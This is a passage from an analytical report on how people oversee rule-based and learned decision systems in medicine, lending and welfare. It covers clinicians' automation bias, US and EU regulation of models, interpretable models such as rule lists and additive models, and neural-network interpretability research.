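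Later evidence is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap-style explanation raised it to 88.5%, not a significant gain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. It also found that explanations sometimes encouraged too much reliance, particularly when they were very reassuring or time was short.

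Experience only partly protects radiologists from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product should be wrong less often, but the radiologists had all the information they needed to disagree.

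A hospital might prefer to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who worked without AI, with every prediction, or with the wrong ones withheld. Withholding the wrong predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but the clinicians missed more cases that needed attention. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A hospital wouldn't have those diagnoses in advance, so its filter would let some wrong predictions through and block some correct ones.

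### Advice from language models

Language models can explain a suggestion in sentences, which a physician may find easier to challenge than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that existing research often finds these models as accurate as physicians at diagnosis, and sometimes more accurate, but that most of it neglects how their explanations influence the physician's decision.

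A physician using a good model does not automatically perform as well as the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their scores reflected their diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models have probably widened the gap between models working alone and physicians working without them.

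More recent work has tested AI in conditions closer to real consultations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that listened to a simulated appointment and made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions. The study reports signs of overreliance. It also cites a later GPT-4 trial in which physicians improved modestly, and work suggesting that physicians benefit more when they have been trained to use AI.

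The obvious danger is that clinicians will follow wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians making diagnoses showed significant automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer's suggestion, when a language model was wrong. Fluent text could make this worse, because it sounds equally confident whether or not it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the same concern but found no study that tested it directly.

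Reviewing a bad outcome requires a record of what happened. With a language model, a hospital can save the question, the patient information, the model's version and the full reply. A reviewer can then see what the physician read, though not how the model reached its suggestion. The hospital has to save the reply at the time, because the supplier may replace the model before the review. The search for the lead-test fault was hampered by an empty change database and a broken log, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its software keeps these records properly.

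Besides the reply, a reviewer needs to know what the physician thought before seeing the model's advice. If the file shows only that the model suggested pneumonia and the physician treated pneumonia, nobody can tell whether the physician relied on the model or reached the diagnosis independently. In the selective prediction study, clinicians reviewed each case before they saw any AI prediction. A hospital could require a one-line diagnosis at that point, which would take a few seconds and show which decisions the advice had changed. Physicians already have a lot of paperwork, so the requirement should probably apply only where a mistake would be dangerous.

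### Is trial evidence enough?

If physicians can't reliably catch a bad model, a hospital might ask for proof that the model works rather than an explanation of how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has long done this with treatments. Clinicians prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they use lithium to stabilise mood without being certain why it works.

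London adds that persuasive explanations have hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and only clinical trials showed the theory was false. Physicians' own judgement is often opaque too, since they can't always say why they treated an unusual patient as they did. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is this patchy, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless something makes up for the lost accuracy.

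Hatherley defends interpretability against this charge, partly because clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret. An accurate model doesn't help patients if physicians ignore it. But this argument depends on what physicians prefer, and the mammogram study suggests that they can be too willing to follow a system they know little about.

A stronger objection is that a trial covers one population and one version of the model. Unlike a lithium tablet, which contains the same substance in every hospital, the second Epic model was tuned separately to each of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, so trials in Oregon and Michigan would have tested different models on different patients. Epic had also replaced the regression model with boosted trees four years after releasing it, so a five-year trial could have produced strong evidence about a model that Epic no longer recommended.

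London's position allows for much of this. London calls for hospitals to use a model only for tasks on which it has been proven, for tests on varied patients and against ordinary care, and for repeated checks as clinical practice changes. The objection therefore shows how demanding these requirements are more than it defeats the argument. The Epic evaluations fall well short of that standard. They measured how well the scores predicted sepsis, but none tested whether the alerts improved patients' outcomes.

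Rules need rechecking too, as the amiodarone alert showed. But someone who can read that rule can see that it depends on a drug code, a start date and one laboratory test, and can tell which changes in the hospital could break it. If the emergency department starts taking blood counts an hour later, the amiodarone rule won't be affected, but Epic's sepsis scores may get worse, because the model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. The hospital would have to follow thousands more patients to find out how much worse.

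## Which legal duties attach to rules and which to models

A bank that replaces its decision table with a learned model may change which official requirements apply, even if it keeps refusing the same people. Some duties apply whatever software makes the decision. Regulation B, for example, requires a US lender to give reasons for a refusal in either case. Other duties depend on how the software works, and regulators have defined the systems these cover quite differently.

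### The US guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervise US banks, issued new guidance on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) (SR 26-2) replaced guidance that had been in place since 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

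The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use. In a footnote, they also exclude generative AI, which produces new content and includes large language models, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out several steps by itself.

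The bank's lending policy therefore falls outside the guidance, then inside, then outside again as the bank changes its software.

**As a decision table, it is probably outside.** The answer may depend on where the 80% utilisation limit in row A came from. A statistical theory arguably underlies the rule if an analyst chose the limit because a regression showed defaults rising once utilisation passed 80%, but not if credit staff chose it from experience. Even then, the bank could reply that row A produces a refusal, not an estimate. The table would look the same either way, so an examiner would need a record of how staff chose the limit.

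Boosted trees that estimate the chance of default meet the guidance's definition of a model because they apply statistical methods. Under the guidance, someone normally validates such a model before its first use by examining the design, assumptions and choice of data, and comparing its predictions with what borrowers actually did. The bank then monitors the model in use. The agencies also describe "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. A scorecard fitted to past loans probably meets the definition too, even though anyone can read it, because the definition doesn't depend on legibility.

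If the bank instead writes the policy in prose and has a language model apply it, the system again falls outside the model risk guidance. Under the footnote, the bank is still expected to determine suitable controls through its general risk management, but the detailed account of validation no longer applies. The bank therefore has a system that is harder to test and less guidance on how to test it. Mixed systems are more awkward still because the guidance may cover only part of them. If a language model rates an applicant's letter and passes the rating to the boosted trees, the guidance covers only the trees. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a paper from a consultancy that sells banks help with model risk, notes that agentic systems often contain traditional models, which blurs the boundary.

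### How much it matters to be inside

The guidance is weaker than its detail suggests. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do unusual business. They also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way.

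A bank also has some discretion to decide that a model is not important enough for close attention. Under the guidance, this depends on the model's purpose and the bank's exposure to it, which the bank can measure by portfolio size. Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets has $40 million, or 0.08% of its assets, in small personal loans. The bank may still use the model behind those loans to refuse 10,000 people a year. If it deems the model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, track its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

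Those 10,000 people barely affect the calculation, because the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which in practice mostly means consequences for the bank. According to CRA, the 2011 guidance also mentioned poor strategic decisions and damage to reputation. CRA advises banks to keep weighing non-financial harm, partly because fair lending violations tend to become expensive.

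### The missing request for information

In April the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In written testimony in June, the OCC (2026) said that the agencies had revised the guidance "to avoid impeding banks' use of AI" and still planned to ask what further guidance would help. The OCC's 2026 bulletins (as of 2 December) and news releases (as of 4 December) include no such request.

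On 4 November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems and explicitly covers lending decisions, so it fills part of the gap that the April footnote left. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists steps a bank might take. For the loan policy, the bank could document what the language model may decide, which data it may use, and when a person has to step in. It could monitor rare but harmful errors as well as average performance, which is sensible for a system that may handle thousands of ordinary applications well and an unusual letter badly.

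The framework offers suggestions and sets no enforceable standards for banks. But Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations. So a bank that uses a language model can expect questions, even though it has had little official advice on what a good answer would be.

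### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act also excludes some rule-based software. It defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer from input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. An introductory passage states that the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

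The bank's three-row table seems to fit that exclusion, but MYCIN might not. Under the same passage, some systems that infer from knowledge people have encoded count as AI, and MYCIN chained hundreds of rules together to reach conclusions about a patient. A bank whose engine chains many rules therefore can't be sure the engine is outside the Act just because its staff wrote every rule. The status of traditional scorecards is also uncertain, because the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 put some uses of logistic regression outside the definition, so lenders can argue that such a scorecard is not AI.

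If a system does count as AI, most of the duties depend on how it is used. According to CRA, the Act treats AI as high-risk if it assesses individuals' creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and a formal assessment that the system meets the requirements. Both the boosted trees and the language model would be high-risk if the bank used them to assess individual applicants. A US bank with customers in the EU could therefore face strict duties there for a language model that the US guidance does not cover. Car insurance is not on the high-risk list, so these duties would not apply to a model that prices cover for young drivers.

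The high-risk list also includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. A learned model that a European government used to find overpaid benefits would therefore be high-risk. Robodebt's division by 26 would probably not count as AI, regardless of how many people it harmed.

The high-risk duties were due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. CRA reports that the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on 7 May to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The change still needed formal adoption, which CRA expected before August.

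### A right to an explanation for either kind of system

EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation when a company makes a decision about them entirely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. This right applies whether the company uses a rules engine or a neural network.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice set out what the explanation must contain, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that the company could instead explain how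 far different personal data would have changed the result.

In the loan example, the decision table makes it easy to see what would have changed the outcome for the applicant. If utilisation had been 80% or below, row A would not have applied, and the bank would have referred the case to a loan officer because of the six inquiries. With the boosted trees, the bank can rerun the model with utilisation at 30% and report that the applicant would have got the loan. This is more useful than the notice based on the two largest Shapley shares, because that notice would not mention utilisation.

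This right doesn't apply to a decision if the lender gives staff a genuine say in it. But in an earlier case from 2023, the court held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Companies can't withhold information simply by citing trade secrets. They have to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

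### Software that advises clinicians

How US law treats medical software depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device, and so avoids regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets several conditions. For instance, it must not analyse medical images, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

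The condition does not mention rules or learned models, but rules can meet it much more easily. A physician can check the amiodarone alert against the patient's record, but not Epic's sepsis score. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software counted as a device if it detected a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raised an alert. The agency relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026 and, among other changes, chose not to enforce device requirements for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

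A supplier can try to make a learned model reviewable by describing its inputs, logic, training data and test results. The law relies on the assumption that a clinician who can review the basis for the model's advice can spot bad advice, but the experiment with heatmaps on X-rays gives some reason to doubt this.

Separate federal rules determine what suppliers of certified hospital record software must disclose. From January 2025, they required 13 items for rule-based tools that draw on published evidence, such as the source of the evidence and whether the tool uses the patient's race. For predictive tools, which learn relationships from training data, they required 31 items, including details of the training data, test results and how the developer monitors the tool's validity over time. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements.

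Asking for training data makes sense only for learned models, since hand-coded rules have none. Monitoring makes sense for rules too, because they can also fail in use, as the amiodarone alert did. Citing the medical evidence behind that alert would not have revealed the fault.

### Do the lines follow the risk?

For a personal loan that software alone decides, the main duties are as follows:

| Duty | Decision table | Boosted trees | Language model |
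|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on model risk (not enforceable) | probably outside | inside | outside |
| US duty to give reasons for a refusal | applies | applies | applies |
| EU high-risk duties, once they apply | probably outside | inside | inside |
| EU right to an explanation | applies | applies | applies |

There is a reasonable case for treating rules differently from models. Much of model validation consists of comparing estimates with outcomes, and a rule whose output is "refuse" produces no estimate. Staff can read rules, and a program can check them for gaps and conflicts. A large bank also has many trivial rules, such as rounding payments to the nearest cent. If its validators had to review them all, they would have less time for the models used to decide who gets a mortgage.

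But a rule can depend on a prediction without stating it. Row A refuses applicants because someone at the bank believes that people like them will default too often. Robodebt relied on the assumption that people earned roughly the same amount every fortnight, which officials could have tested by comparing averaged income with a few hundred people's payslips. The US agencies recommend the same kind of check for models. A bank is free to check its rules this way too, but the guidance does not prompt it to.

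The OCC (2026) suggests a framework that classifies systems by their potential consequences, the power they have and the degree of human oversight, rather than by their technical sophistication. It notes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

Canada and the United Kingdom have gone further. According to CRA, Canada's guideline treats essentially any algorithm that turns data into an output as a model, so all three versions of the loan policy would probably count. British regulators ask banks to consider applying the relevant parts of their model controls to complex decision rules with a material effect on the business, even if they are not models. The British approach is probably the better compromise, because a bank would test a complicated set of rules that refuses thousands of people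 but could ignore the rule that rounds payments.

The US agencies, by contrast, left out language models because the technology was new and changing quickly. Commentators disagree about what banks should take from this. One American Banker article criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Another argues that the agencies left the technology out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, not necessarily because governance doesn't apply. CRA similarly thinks that just saying the old principles still apply would have been little practical help.

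Detailed tests might be out of date within a year, which is a fair reason not to prescribe them. The case for leaving out basic tests is much weaker, because a bank can compare a language model's loan decisions with repayment records and have an independent expert challenge its design, whichever model it uses and however often the supplier updates it.

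## Learned models built or opened to be read

The bank's scorecard was fitted by regression on past loans, yet anyone can read it in full. Other learned models can be readable too if the developer restricts their form before fitting, such as by limiting the number of rules, keeping the inputs from combining freely, or fixing whether an input can raise or lower the result. Researchers have also tried to read neural networks after training, with more modest results.

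### Short rule lists

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a complete learned model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
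4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like somebody's rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS chose it using data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\text{share of past cases the list gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

The number λ is the smallest reduction in error that justifies adding a rule. At 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point, so with 10,000 past loans it must correct at least 100 mistakes. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard large groups of them at once. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

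An overseer can read this list like the bank's decision table under a "first hit" policy. Anyone who thinks a prediction should not depend on sex can immediately object to the first rule. They can also see that if it were deleted, a 19-year-old man would go through the remaining rules like everybody else.

The penalty on each rule has a drawback that isn't visible in the finished list. At a λ of 0.01, a rule that applies to fewer than 1% of past cases can never be included, even if the list gets all of those cases wrong. If the bank wanted an exception for applicants who missed a payment while in hospital, staff would probably have to add it by hand.

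A related program, RiskSLIM, produces short scorecards with whole-number points. Rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression also gives whole numbers, but Rudin reports that this tends to make the scorecard less accurate.

### One curve per input

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights. For the chance of default *p*, it has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

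Here β₀ is a starting value and each *f* with one input is a curve. A scorecard is a coarse version of this model in which every curve has only a few flat steps. The optional last sum holds terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as coloured grids.

The bank's three boosted trees happen to fit this form. Tree 2 is a curve for missed payments that rises from 0 to 3, and Tree 3 is a curve for inquiries. Tree 1 is a grid for history and utilisation, with a value of 4 where history is short and utilisation is high, and 0 everywhere else.

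A boosted model usually can't be drawn as a set of simple graphs, because each tree may combine several inputs. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model, avoids this by limiting each tree to one input or one chosen pair. If 200 trees use only utilisation, their sum depends only on utilisation, and the developer can draw it as a single curve. The curve represents those trees exactly, which a post-hoc explanation may not do.

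An overseer can see from the curve at what level card use starts to count against an applicant and how much it counts. Staff can also flatten or redraw one curve without refitting the model or changing the other curves.

### Boosted trees that can move only one way

A lender that wants to keep ordinary boosted trees can still impose a monotone constraint, for example that an extra missed payment never lowers the predicted risk. Without the constraint, a model may learn the opposite. Suppose the lender had lent to only a few people with three missed payments, all of whom had a wealthy relative to guarantee the loan. They repaid, so the model could treat the third missed payment as a sign of lower risk.

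The program applies the constraint as it builds each tree. It rejects any split on missed payments that would give the side with more missed payments a lower value. It also limits the values of the leaves below that split, so that a later split can't reverse the order. Each tree's output then rises or stays level as missed payments increase, and so does the sum of the outputs.

This gives an overseer one statement that holds for every applicant, with no need to run a verifier. But the overseer can't tell from it how much a missed payment counts, or whether it counts for more when the credit history is short. Staff can add or drop a constraint if they refit the model each time, but they can't set exactly how much a factor counts.

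### The pneumonia model

The best-known case for readable models comes from an American research project of the mid-1990s. It tested whether learned models could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

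The project also tried a less accurate program that learned if-then rules. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent home the patients who most needed intensive care.

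The researchers were sure the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they worried because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

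Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model used 46 inputs and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and a reader could see this at a glance. An expert could remove the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

The curves revealed other problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma, and no one on the original project had noticed either effect. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because someone had apparently entered every normal rate as zero. In the data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120.

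Deleting the asthma column and retraining, the obvious repair for an opaque model, could easily fail because wheezing was also an input, and the retrained model might use it to pick out many of the same patients. Redrawing a curve after training leaves the other curves unchanged, though they may already contain part of the effect.

The repair would lower the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Caruana (2022) points out in a later talk that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, whereas a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without it. That could not be estimated from the records for asthma patients, since few of them had gone without intensive care. Someone with medical knowledge had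 to notice the problem and decide what the curve should look like.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or its owner keeps it secret. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use a readable model instead of a black box with a post-hoc explanation.

Rudin's main argument is that an explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and nobody knows which. It may also reach the same outputs in a different way. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have relied only on factors such as age and criminal history,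 which are correlated with race.

Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each has a 1% chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS in Broward County and needs only age, sex and prior offences. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, which makes it an awkward example for an argument about learned models. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could read the model if its owner published it.

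Rudin argues that an accurate, readable model is likely to exist because a limited amount of data usually leaves room for many different models that predict about equally well, and a large and varied collection of them probably includes a simple one. She sees this abundance as a chance to pick a model that people can check, while D'Amour and colleagues treated it as a danger because models with equal test scores behaved differently elsewhere. Rudin's argument doesn't guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists for any particular dataset.

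Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs as well. A milder rule would require organisations to report how accurate a readable model was on the same task. This seems hard to object to, because it would cost a bank little and would show an overseer how much accuracy the bank gained by using a black box.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

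Caruana and colleagues compared several methods on the pneumonia data and on a larger set of records used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For credit, the broadest recent comparison comes from Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, who tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The AUCs were as follows:

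| Task | Logistic regression | Additive model with pairs | Best boosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Loan default (average of 14 datasets) | 0.715 | not tested | 0.750 |

On the hospital data, the additive model matched or beat boosting. But the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to review, so Caruana and colleagues looked at the terms that contributed most for individual patients. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the largest contribution came from having had 40 earlier hospital stays. This method explains a prediction well, but it would not reveal a fault like the asthma term unless the reviewer happened to pick a patient whose prediction it strongly affected.

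On the loan data, boosted trees correctly ranked 3.5 more pairs in every hundred than logistic regression did. Baesens and colleagues didn't test an additive model with curves, so their results don't show how much of the gap such a model would close. In a 2018 contest run by the credit scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model still won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable and opaque entries. Some of the larger gap in FinRegLab's test may have come from extra information, since its boosted trees used hundreds of features.

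Comparisons across many subjects mostly favour additive models. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Three of the six researchers had helped develop one of the leading additive models, so the result calls for some caution. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranks the explainable boosting machine above XGBoost on a collection of datasets for predicting amounts.

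The choice of method is less clear for loan default, which is a yes-or-no outcome. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the leaders at predicting amounts, but no method led consistently on yes-or-no outcomes, so a bank would have to try several on its own loans. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took much longer to train.

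Newer opaque models may increase the predictive performance that a bank gives up by insisting on legibility. TabPFN-3 performed best on the loan data, with an AUC of 0.764. It is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on a large collection of other tables. A bank gives it past loans together with a new application, and it makes a prediction without being fitted to the bank's data. The bank therefore has no fitted coefficients, trees or curves for an overseer to inspect. TabPFN-3 also understated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. A bank could correct that with a separate adjustment, but logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 points.

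Accuracy is a much stronger argument for opaque models when the input is text or an image. Baesens and colleagues call neural networks the uncontested state of the art for these inputs. A rule list can't make sensible use of a single pixel, and an additive model would need a curve for each one.

Rudin's alternative for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training examples. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head with one typical sparrow's head and the feathers with another's, and add up the similarities. The reader can see the comparisons the network actually used, but can't follow how it calculated the similarity between two heads.

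### Audits instead of simple models

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, argue that a regulator who insists on simple models can leave both the lender and the public worse off. They consider a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a lender's model and whose aims differ somewhat from the lender's. If that difference is limited and the best predictions need a complex model, requiring a fully transparent one is inefficient. The regulator does better to allow the complex model and design the audit around the harm the lender has least reason to avoid, such as racial disparities.

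The three economists also tested this on consumer lending. Complex models with targeted audits did better than simple, transparent ones by both the lender's and the regulator's standards.

The argument is weaker where an additive model predicts almost as well as boosted trees, because using the additive model then sacrifices little accuracy. A targeted audit also requires the auditor to know what to test for. An auditor who checked the pneumonia networks for racial disparities would have had no reason to test asthma, let alone chest pain. Reading the additive model exposed patterns that nobody had thought to look for.

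Lenders' and regulators' standards may also omit something that matters to applicants. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal can dispute a curve or a rule, but a favourable audit of the whole portfolio doesn't give them anything specific to dispute.

### Do people catch more errors with a readable model?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. Everyone received predictions from models that behaved identically, but the experiments varied the number of inputs and whether participants could see how the model worked.

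People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following its advice when they should have. They were also worse than people who saw a black box at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

This casts doubt on the idea that a loan officer or nurse will catch errors by reading the model along with each case. It is less of a problem for the pneumonia example, where specialists studied the whole model before anyone used it and had the medical knowledge to find the asthma term suspicious. The experiments suggest that a bank should have experts review the curves in advance and shouldn't assume that displaying them with every application will help.

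Even an expert can misread a curve. Clark et al. (2025), in *Correcting Misinterpretations of Additive Models*, warn about suppression, where a model uses one input mainly to correct another. For example, if holiday shopping raises everyone's card balances in December, a model might subtract some risk for December applications to cancel out the temporary increase. A reader who saw only the curve for the month could wrongly conclude that people who apply in December are more reliable.

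### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair and readable model for checking welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the result, an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, which did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. The model flagged applications that might contain mistakes, and an investigator could then ask for the applicant's bank statements or visit their home.

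The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without any consequences for the applicants, and had people check the results. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. Among the applicants it flagged, however, the share flagged wrongly was higher for Dutch applicants, at 39.6% compared with 33.3% for the others. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged in each group, because an unjustified investigation burdens the person investigated.

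Staff changed how much each past case counted in training, according to the applicant's nationality and whether the application had deserved investigation. This removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western nationals. The city then used the revised model on real applications from June to August 2023.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly any more likely to find a problem than those under the old process. In November 2023 the city announced it was dropping the model.

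Reading the 15 curves could not have revealed these differences, because none of the curves was for nationality or gender. How often a model wrongly flags women depends on how they differ from men on all 15 inputs, and on who applies that summer. The city found the problem by auditing outcomes across groups, which it would also have had to do with an opaque model. The readable curves may still have helped people challenge particular inputs.

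The training data had faults that were easier to spot in advance. More than half of the past cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but staff had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. As with the health algorithm that predicted cost, it was more useful to examine the definition of the target than the model itself.

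### Opening up neural networks

Developers can also try to make a trained neural network readable. One method is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the first network's internal activity into a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given case. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as a short credit history combined with high card use.

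*XNNTab* (2025) applies this to small networks for tabular data. On a 0-to-100 accuracy scale, the readable version scored within about two points of XGBoost on six of seven datasets and more than six points behind on the seventh. Logistic regression did far worse than the readable network on four of the seven, so the method kept much of the advantage of a more flexible model. But a feature's name describes the cases that activate it, and a name that fits most of them may be wrong for the rest. A written rule doesn't have this problem, because its text determines exactly when it applies.

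Language models are much harder to interpret. The Anthropic researchers who examined how a Claude model added 36 and 59 used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the model with a more readable substitute and follows how the substitute's features influence each other on a single prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step that represented Texas. Replacing it with California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. This is better evidence than the model's own account of its reasoning because it shows that the step affected the answer.

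The method was slow and captured only part of the computation. In 2025, a person needed several hours to understand the trace of a prompt with a few dozen words, while a loan application and the bank's policy could contain thousands of words.

In late 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each unit was connected to only a few others. They could follow the whole mechanism for one simple task, closing a quotation in computer code with the same mark that opened it. The model detected the opening mark, recorded whether it was single or double, and copied that information to the end of the text. These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and much of what they did remained unexplained.

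Unlike a rule set, which covers every case that could come up, a circuit trace covers only one prompt. If the bank traced why its language model rated an applicant's letter as unconvincing, the trace would only partly explain that refusal, and the bank would need a new one for the next letter.

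## Rules that guard a learned model

An organisation that can't read its learned model can still limit what the model does by writing guards, which are rules outside the model that can block or change its output. When the model proposes a loan or a dose, the guards determine whether the proposal goes ahead. An overseer can read and check these rules even if nobody can read the model.

### Cut-offs, dose limits and backup controllers

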